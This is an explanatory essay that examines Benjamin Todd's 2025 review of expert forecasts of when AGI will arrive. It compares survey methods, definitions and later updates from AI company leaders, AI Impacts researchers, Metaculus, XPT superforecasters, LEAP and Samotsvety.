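# Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive

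## What Todd asked and what he found

In *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, first published on 21 March 2025, Benjamin Todd reviewed five groups' forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is AI that matches or beats humans across most intellectual work. The groups were the leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, the "superforecasters" who took part in a 2022 tournament, and Samotsvety, a small team of highly successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI. Todd concluded that all five had moved their forecasts earlier, that none was especially reliable, and that expert opinion could neither establish nor rule out that AGI would arrive before 2030.

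Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He ran it for its first ten years, as it grew out of an Oxford student society, and is now its president. He has a degree in physics and philosophy and writes the review as a non-expert. He argues that non-experts can't simply ask the experts about AGI, as they can on most technical subjects, because there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The people who build the systems have money and reputations at stake, while people with a proven record in forecasting often know little about AI. He therefore compared the groups and asked what a reader could learn from each despite its flaws.

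The answer mattered to Todd's own organisation. The day before the review came out, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would turn its proactive work towards a safe transition to a world with AGI. One reason Bowerman gave was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Todd also wrote the review as a supplement to a longer 80,000 Hours article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, in which he argues from trends in computing power and algorithms that people should take that possibility very seriously. He now advises an AI-focused hedge fund and the research group Epoch AI. Todd considers what each group of forecasters already leaned towards and stood to gain, and readers can fairly consider the same about him. His leanings and interests don't make his figures wrong, and readers can check most of the figures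 against the original forecasts.

### How to read a timeline

Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a "timeline", and say that someone who expects it soon has short timelines. A careful timeline spreads probability over many years instead of naming a single one. The median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, and the 25% date is the year by which they think there is a 25% chance.

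Metaculus combines many people's probability forecasts. In December 2024, according to an earlier version of the review at 80,000 Hours, its forecasters gave on average a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. This implies a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2027 but by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would arrive later or never. The forecasters gave a 75% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027, so the 25% date is not a prediction that it will arrive that year.

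Todd compares his five groups by their 25% dates, which makes them look closer together than their median dates would. The published researchers' 25% date was about 2032, five years after Metaculus's, but their median date was 2047, sixteen years after Metaculus's median. The superforecasters had a 25% date of 2047, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median date as 2060. Across these three groups, the 25% dates span 20 years and the median dates 29. Todd does not explain why he preferred the 25% dates. They suit a reader who wants to know how soon to start preparing, since a one-in-four chance of something this large is already a reason to act, but they are less useful for seeing how far the groups disagree over the longer run.

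The date experts give also depends on which milestone they are asked about. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some of the AI researchers in its survey about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Although the two sound almost the same, the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. A commenter under *When do experts think human level AI will be created*, an online article that reported only the earlier date, objected that the difference mattered because most readers would not live to see 2116.

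Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. In his longer article, Todd describes AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which requires no robot. The forecasting company FutureSearch also counted only "purely cognitive labor" when it charted how individual forecasters had changed their minds, though it conceded that the definition was a stretch for some of them. Metaculus includes robotic abilities among the four conditions in its definition. If robots lag behind software, AGI in Todd's sense could arrive years before AGI in the Metaculus sense, and two forecasters using these different definitions would give different dates even if they expected the same future.

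Finally, a group's forecast is shaped by selection effects. People who expect little from AI are less likely to work at an AI company or forecast AI progress on a website, so those who do these things lean towards early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes what looks like a clear case. Of the participants in that forecasting exercise, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed had a median date 17 years later for what was nominally the same thing. Part of that gap may reflect the progress AI made between the two surveys, but the difference in who answered is an obvious possible explanation for much of the rest.

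### The five forecasts

Todd's summary table lists each group's strengths and weaknesses beside its 25% date. The version below keeps the dates and definitions, ordered from the earliest forecast to the latest.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% date | What the group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | AGI, without a clear definition |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | AGI under a four-part definition that includes robotic manipulation |
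| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | AGI, same definition as Metaculus |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | HLMI |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | AGI, same definition as Metaculus |

Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments on near-term political and economic questions. Todd draws on the answers of 33 superforecasters who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

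Todd did not arrive at all five dates in his table in the same way. Samotsvety gave a roughly 28% chance of AGI by 2030, and Todd worked back from that to a 25% date of about 2029, which is a small and reasonable step. The date for company leaders is harder to trace. Todd writes that they expect AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030, but his table lists 2026. Perhaps he took the range as their central guess and put the 25% date a little before it, but he does not show the step. For the superforecasters, he gives 2048 in the text and 2047 in the table, an inconsequential difference.

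The most informative comparison in the table is among Metaculus, Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters, who by Todd's account all used the same definition of AGI, one that includes robotic abilities. Their 25% dates still range from 2027 to 2047, a gap that differences in definition cannot explain. Timing might explain some of it. The XPT superforecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas the Metaculus figure comes from more than two years later, and many people changed their minds in between. Todd allows for this when he notes that the researchers would probably have given earlier dates in 2025 than they did in 2023. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who the forecasters were and how much they knew about AI.

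### Three conclusions

Todd puts his findings at the top of the review:

1. "Every group shortened their estimates in recent years."
2. "AGI before 2030 seems within the range of expert opinion, even if many disagree."
3. None of the forecasts looks especially reliable, and so they "neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon".

The first claim is about the direction in which the groups' estimates moved, and it is weaker than a claim that the groups agree. Suppose one group moves its 25% date from 2040 to 2030 and another moves from 2070 to 2065. Both have shortened their estimates, but the gap between them has grown from 30 years to 35. Todd does not write that the groups were converging, and his table, whose first and last dates are 21 years apart, would be poor evidence for it.

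The first conclusion goes slightly further than his evidence, even as a claim about direction. He describes a change for four of the groups. The median on Metaculus had been 50 years away as recently as 2020. The researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Samotsvety's 2023 forecast was considerably earlier than its 2022 one, and company leaders "appear to have recently shortened their estimates". But he cites only one forecast from the XPT superforecasters, made in 2022. Their estimates may well have moved since, as he plainly suspects, but the review contains no second figure to show it.

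The second conclusion is a much weaker claim. AGI before 2030 is "within the range" as long as a fair share of informed people give it a serious chance, and three of the five groups gave it at least a 25% chance. A reader could accept this and still think 2050 is more likely.

In the third, Todd is judging the forecasts as evidence, not claiming that the chance of AGI by 2030 is about even or that nobody can say anything about it. He bases his own view mainly on the trends behind AI progress. In the October 2026 update of his longer article, he put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and called it overconfident to put the chance before 2030 below 10%. He also gave a very rough 40% to a scenario in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, and warned that his numbers could shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

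### Later versions of the review

The review has appeared under several titles. Todd sent it to his Substack subscribers on 9 April 2025 as "Shortening AGI timelines: a review of expert forecasts". He posted it the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, where one list of his posts gives its title as "What can we learn from expert AGI forecasts?". The version now on the website of the charity 80,000 Hours is called *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

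Todd's argument has stayed the same, with few changes to the text. At some point after April 2025, the website version gained a sentence on AI 2027, a scenario project involving Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders. That sentence cites a forecast of roughly a 25% chance that "superhuman coders" would arrive in 2027. In a larger change, the Metaculus figures from December 2024 were replaced with those from February 2026, which give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The newer figures are based on nearly 2,000 responses, up from just over 1,000. Todd also acknowledges in a new sentence that both dates had moved two years later.

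The median forecast moved later by more than the fourteen months between the two readings, so the expected wait for AGI grew from about six years to about seven. The summary table still lists Metaculus at 2027, with the label "January 2025", so the article now contains two 25% dates for the same group, two years apart. A reader who looks only at the table will see the older, earlier date. The three conclusions are also unchanged. The newer figures would not contradict them, since 2029 is still before 2030 and a median seven years away is still far closer than the 50 years forecast in 2020. But the first conclusion now holds for Metaculus only over the longer period since 2020.

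The dates of the two readings matter too, because opinion swung widely between them. Short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI presented o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*). Todd was writing at the height of that mood. By early 2026 many experts had longer timelines than a year before, but these shortened again within weeks as evidence of faster progress accumulated, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The February 2026 figures come from around that turning point, so later that year the same forecasters may have expected AGI sooner than those figures suggest.

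## AI company leaders and published AI researchers

Company leaders have the earliest 25% date in Todd's table, 2026, and theirs is the only one of the five forecasts that nobody collected systematically. Todd doesn't quote any of them or report a survey in his 80,000 Hours review. He inferred a range of two to five years from their public remarks, then guessed the 25% date from that range.

### What company leaders said

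Company leaders' remarks from the time roughly fit Todd's range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Big Technology podcast in January 2025 that AGI, by which he meant a system with all human cognitive abilities, was probably three to five years away. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that month that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

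None of these remarks includes a probability. Amodei's is the closest to the 2026 in Todd's table, but someone who thinks something could happen by a certain year may give it much less than a one-in-four chance. The three men were also describing different systems, which is presumably why that row of the table says "unclear definition".

Todd discounted company leaders' views because of selection effects and because hype helps them raise money. He still thought their views were worth considering, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and had been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. He guessed that progress would be slower than they expected, perhaps by only a few years.

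An executive who has watched an unreleased model at work has good evidence about the coming year, but much weaker evidence about whether the three generations after that will improve as fast. Hype to attract investors better explains why leaders' AGI dates are early than why those dates had recently moved earlier, since the companies had been raising money all along.

Company leaders still expected AGI soon in late 2026. In October, Hassabis said it was two to three years away and described himself as "updating nearer and nearer", according to *The Free Press Journal* in *'It's Soon'* (2026). That implies 2028 or 2029, compared with 2028 to 2030 in his January 2025 estimate, so his expected date has moved only slightly. In November, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported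 in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Most forecasts by outside experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, fell far short of the leaders' predictions. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd judged that events since his 2025 review had shown the leaders to be only a little too optimistic.

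### How AI Impacts surveyed researchers

Todd turned to published researchers because a wider group, including academics, should lean less towards early dates than people who work directly on AGI. His figures come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), reported in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They wrote to around 20,000 people in autumn 2023, and 2,778 took part.

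The survey had a response rate of 15%. Katja Grace, who leads it, defends this rate in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The AI Impacts team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to sign up. According to the FAQ, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for that would make the survey's overall forecast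 slightly earlier, but it wouldn't correct for any tendency of people who are excited about the future of AI to reply more often.

The team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent's answers therefore gave three years, each paired with a probability.

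The wording made a large difference. The group's median date was 17 years away when people answered with years and 34 years away when they answered with probabilities. In the unprocessed answers, which Tom Adamczewski tabulated when he reanalysed the survey, the typical respondent asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20, while the typical respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

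To combine the answers, they first fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gave an implied probability for every year, including years the questions didn't mention. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The group's median date is the year this average reaches 50%, so it isn't the answer of a middle-ranking researcher, though people often describe it that way.

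The difference matters most for the early dates that Todd relies on. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 2%, 5% and 68%. The median is 5%, but the average is 25%, which makes 2035 the group's 25% date even though two of the three think HLMI is very unlikely by then. When answers are averaged, a minority who expect AI to advance very quickly can make the group's early dates much earlier.

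By this method, the survey produced the following forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour.

| Milestone | 10% date, 2023 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey | 50% date, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median date for HLMI moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then fell by 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Todd takes this as a sign that these systems surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

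He also writes that most of their forecasts for specific tasks "declined significantly" between the two surveys, which overstates the change. The researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later dates for the other 11, and the average shift was one year. Their expectations for particular abilities barely changed, while their date for machines outperforming people at everything became much earlier. It's hard to see how both could result from carefully rethinking the same evidence.

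### All tasks and all occupations

The survey's median date for full automation is 69 years later than its median date for HLMI. Todd can't see why all occupations should take so much longer than all tasks, since "occupations are just bundles of tasks". He suggests that respondents may have pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines are better at every task, or that they may not have thought carefully about the questions.

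The priest explanation fits the wording badly. In both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. The explanation also fits badly with the jobs respondents named when asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many of these AI researchers apparently thought that jobs like their own would be among the last that machines could do.

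Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and offer several possible causes without settling on one. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

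Of these, the questions about particular jobs seem most likely to have had a large effect. Picturing a robot surgeon brings to mind a specific difficulty that is easy to overlook when asked about "every task". The assumption about science could explain the gap only if respondents expected a very serious disruption. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not limited to one year.

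Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and weights their answers equally when pooling them. He argues that the survey team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely. He also worries that readers who see two results will pick the one they like. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the date for tasks.

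He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distribution, which often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, with a more flexible curve that can. The new curve hardly affected the result, but together his changes give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 date usually reported.

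Todd's 25% date of about 2032 for researchers is roughly what the original method yields for HLMI. Adamczewski's table shows a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 under that method. Adamczewski's preferred analysis puts the 25% date around 2050, which would make the researchers' forecast the latest of the five groups, later even than that of the 2022 superforecasters.

The 2050 date is uncertain too. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. If respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently, combining their answers doesn't produce a forecast for either. HLMI is also harder to reach than AGI in Todd's sense, because "every task" is a very high bar, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*. Respondents might well have given earlier dates for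 an AI that could do most intellectual work.

The range of individual opinion is more informative than any of these single dates. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Because they disagree so widely, the group's date depends largely on how their answers are averaged. Todd takes the survey to show that a significant fraction of researchers in 2023 thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility, even if many others were sceptical. The answers support this much less precise conclusion under either analysis.

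### Some smaller figures in the review

Not all of the other survey numbers Todd cites match the published results. He says researchers gave a 20% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2079. Using the original method, Adamczewski puts the 20% date at 2051, between the 10% date of 2037 and the 50% date of 2116. Todd may have used a version that took the median of the answers, which gives later dates at low probabilities. His figure makes the researchers look more sceptical than the paper does, so the discrepancy doesn't help his case for taking early AGI seriously.

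He also reports a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and, in a footnote, 10% by 2043. Those years are ten and twenty years after the survey, two of the horizons in the fixed-years version of the question, so the figures probably come only from the half of respondents who were asked that version. That half consistently gave later dates. But respondents thought there was an even chance that within 19 years AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, which is a large part of the same job.

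Todd uses simple Python code as an example of researchers being too pessimistic. He writes that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to be able to write it until around 2027, and that in 2023, when AI could perhaps already do so, they moved the date to 2025. This is decent evidence that they were slow to respond to existing progress. His table describes some of their answers as false, but the example is weaker evidence for that, because a 50% chance by 2025 allows for success in 2023 or 2024. Only early arrivals across many tasks would show that the researchers' probabilities were badly off.

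Todd's remark that researchers see "about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion" once machines can do all tasks also needs a qualification. Survey respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate was 20% for explosive progress within two years of HLMI, and 10% for AI vastly better than humans in the same period.

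### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, three months before Todd's review first appeared, but did not publish the results until 2026. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which matches Todd's guess that forecasts would move earlier.

The answers about mathematics don't show the same shift. Both surveys asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023 the researchers' forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. In the 2024 survey the median was about 2054, as Todd reported in October 2026. The four-year difference may only reflect different ways of averaging, but researchers had clearly not become much more hopeful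 about AI solving such problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. The solution came 28 years before the median date the researchers had given less than two years earlier. Other forecasters had also expected slower progress. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, and the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

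The 2023 forecast was inconsistent even before these results. The researchers' median date for HLMI was 2047, three years before their date for solving hard mathematical problems, even though machines can't outperform people at every task until they can solve those problems too. The contradiction may have arisen because different people answered the two questions, but it's another reason to treat the HLMI date as a rough impression.

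The 2024 survey only partly tests Todd's guess. Its respondents answered at the end of 2024, before any of 2025's progress, and AI Impacts' headline supports him more on direction than on size. The 2023 respondents had placed famous open problems in mathematics last among 39 tasks, so AI has now done what they apparently considered the hardest task on the list. Their miss on mathematics doesn't translate directly into an earlier date for HLMI, though, because HLMI depends on whichever task takes longest. The same list included installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which they put 17 years away.

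## Metaculus, the 2022 superforecasters and Samotsvety

Todd's other three groups are all forecasters. Each group answered a different question, although his table gives them the same definition of AGI.

### The Metaculus definition

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened to forecasters in August 2020. Manifold, a prediction market with a copy of the question under the same title, lists the four conditions that a single AI system must meet:

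1. It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with humans, and do their best to unmask the machine.
2. It controls a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions.
3. It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions known as MMLU.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one answer per problem.

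The system must be unified enough to explain its exam answers, for instance, or report on its progress with the car, so a combination of four specialised programs would not count. If nobody demonstrates all four abilities directly, a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts is enough.

Todd considers this definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too lenient because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. Another Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, has no robot test and so gives a rough idea of how much the robotics matters. Its easier conditions include the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In mid or late 2026, the median date on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general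 AI and November 2030 for the full version. The robot test therefore probably adds no more than about three years, and some of that gap must come from the other conditions.

The Turing test may also be too strict, which Todd doesn't mention. Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test and warned that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

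Todd is also right that the definition is too lenient. The exam questions and programming problems are short and have known answers. A clever judge could use the Turing test to look for poor planning or a lack of original ideas, but would find only weaknesses that show within two hours. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to run a month-long project or make a scientific discovery. Because the definition is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others, no simple correction would turn the Metaculus date into a date for AGI in Todd's sense.

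### How the Metaculus forecast moved

| Date of forecast | 25% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | 2040 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Mid to late 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 or later | – | April 2030 |

Metaculus is the only one of the five groups whose dates are known to have moved later after Todd's review, but they have since moved earlier again. The median had begun to move back by mid-March 2026, when the Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page. The latest estimate on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters, is 15 April 2030. The median had previously reached April 2030 by early 2025. That date is now less than three and a half years away.

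Todd's series starts with a median of 50 years away in 2020, which is harder to confirm. Users who followed this question recorded a median of about 2032 late that year, 2047 by October 2021 and 2036 in spring 2022. The Decoder reported that the median for weakly general AI was 30 years away in early 2020. Todd may have taken his figure from a chart for another question.

The starting point matters for Todd's claim that every group had shortened its estimates. By February 2026, the Metaculus median date was 14 years earlier than at its 2021 peak but a year later than in late 2020. The expected wait had still shrunk since late 2020, from about twelve years to seven.

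Some of the movement may also have come from newcomers rather than existing forecasters changing their minds. In spring 2022, as the median fell, the number of forecasters on the question grew from 284 to 354 in about a month. A burst of exciting news is likely to attract people who are already keen on AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute selected 169 participants for the XPT: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Over four months, they made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute gave prizes for well-argued explanations. It couldn't wait decades to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

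Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered the question about advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median date as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. Only nine of them specialised in AI, and the median for those nine was also 2046. Superforecasters who expected a long wait argued that making models bigger might stop working, and AGI would then need new breakthroughs. Those who expected it sooner pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

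Todd's 25% date for the superforecasters, 2047 or 2048, is consistent with their 5% date of 2035 and median of 2060. A straight line between those two points gives a 25% date of 2046, and a bell curve through them gives about 2050.

But Todd is wrong to say that the superforecasters used the Metaculus definition. Their question included a Turing test, exam questions and programming problems, but it required the system to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play instead of passing the robot test. The institute describes these conditions as easier than those of the main Metaculus question and harder than those for weakly general AI.

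This makes the disagreement between the two groups larger than it looks in Todd's table. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament's forecasts closed, the Metaculus median was 2040 for the harder definition and 2028 for the easier one. The superforecasters gave 2060 for a definition of intermediate difficulty. ChatGPT can't explain this gap of at least 20 years, because the forecasts date from the same day. The superforecasters' definition was easier than Metaculus's harder one, which should have made their date earlier than 2040. The most likely explanation is who the forecasters were and what they already believed about AI.

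The superforecasters gave even later dates in a survey after the tournament, in which the institute defined AGI in economic terms. It described AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, so the group's 25% date would be later than that. This definition is closer than the four tests to what most people fear or hope for from AGI. But the superforecasters answered the survey without rewards or teamwork, and their answers were inconsistent. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

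### How accurate the superforecasters were

Todd discounted the superforecasters' date because of the tournament's timing, their lack of expertise in AI, and their forecast of how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow, which had already proved wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own accuracy study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, supports Todd's doubts about the superforecasters' AI forecasts. When it was published in September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and on each one the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts had.

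| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad is the leading international maths contest for school students, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had badly underestimated progress on MMLU, which is also part of the Metaculus definition of AGI.

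These four misses are partly related, because better language models improve scores on all such tests at once. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no link between a person's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. The results are a good reason to think the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but they don't show how many years to subtract from 2060.

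### What superforecasters expect now

The best evidence of how superforecasters' views have changed comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. It surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and members of the public.

In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. A footnote in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a higher standard, under which the AI beats top human performance on the vast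 majority of such tasks.

In LEAP, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% date of 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament their forecast had been 14 years later than the experts'.

These dates are conditional, though. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both groups. They then said when this would happen if it happened at all. For someone who gave the median expert answers, the chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. Including the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100 moves this person's 25% date from 2039 to about 2042, and their 50% date from 2050 to the late 2050s.

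The panellists were also predicting the panel's opinion, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised an earlier result for this reason. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress.

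To show why the wording matters, titotal imagines someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and to mistake slower progress for rapid progress 20% of the time. The chance that the panel will call progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

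The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended this kind of question. Even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute will be able to count the panel's votes and score everyone's forecasts. The AGI question is less confusing than the one titotal criticised, because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority rather than a share of the panel. But a panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than they expect for AGI itself.

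The superforecasters' dates of 2060 in the XPT and 2047 in LEAP don't show that their views moved by 13 years, because the XPT date is an unconditional forecast of AI passing four tests, while the LEAP date is a conditional forecast of a panel agreeing that AI can do almost all office work. A question about how important AI would be by 2040, worded identically in LEAP's mid-2025 and spring 2026 surveys, is better evidence of a change. On a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose by about half as much. This is decent evidence that superforecasters have become more impressed by AI since Todd's review, though it doesn't give a new date for AGI.

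### Samotsvety's forecasts

In autumn 2022, Samotsvety's members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They met again on 21 January 2023, and eight of them submitted new forecasts. The average was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median date of 2041.

In a few months, Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2042 had risen from roughly a third to just over a half, a bigger change than its description of the earlier figures as "a bit lower" suggests. The members said they had spent more time on the question and used the latest AI systems themselves. They had also come to rely less on general statistical rules for how often long-sought technologies arrive, and more on imagining how AI would progress year by year.

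Todd reports Samotsvety's forecast for AGI by 2030 as about a 28% chance, but the correct figure is 31%, as other sources report. In Samotsvety's table, 28% is one member's answer, and the eight individual answers range from 20% to 40%. The mistake hardly affects Todd's comparison, because the group gave a 10% chance by 2026, and a straight line from there to either figure for 2030 reaches 25% in about 2029.

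Samotsvety's definition required the AI to pass only an adversarial Turing test against a person who outperforms 95% of the population on a range of knowledge questions and can consult experts. It had no robot, exam or programming tests. The AI would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Members were told to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its letter, so they may not all have pictured the same system.

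Their record is also only partly relevant to AGI. Samotsvety notes that its own record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part in its AGI forecast. Its estimate for 2030 also depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and the group thought AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict.

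### Eli Lifland and the AI Futures Project

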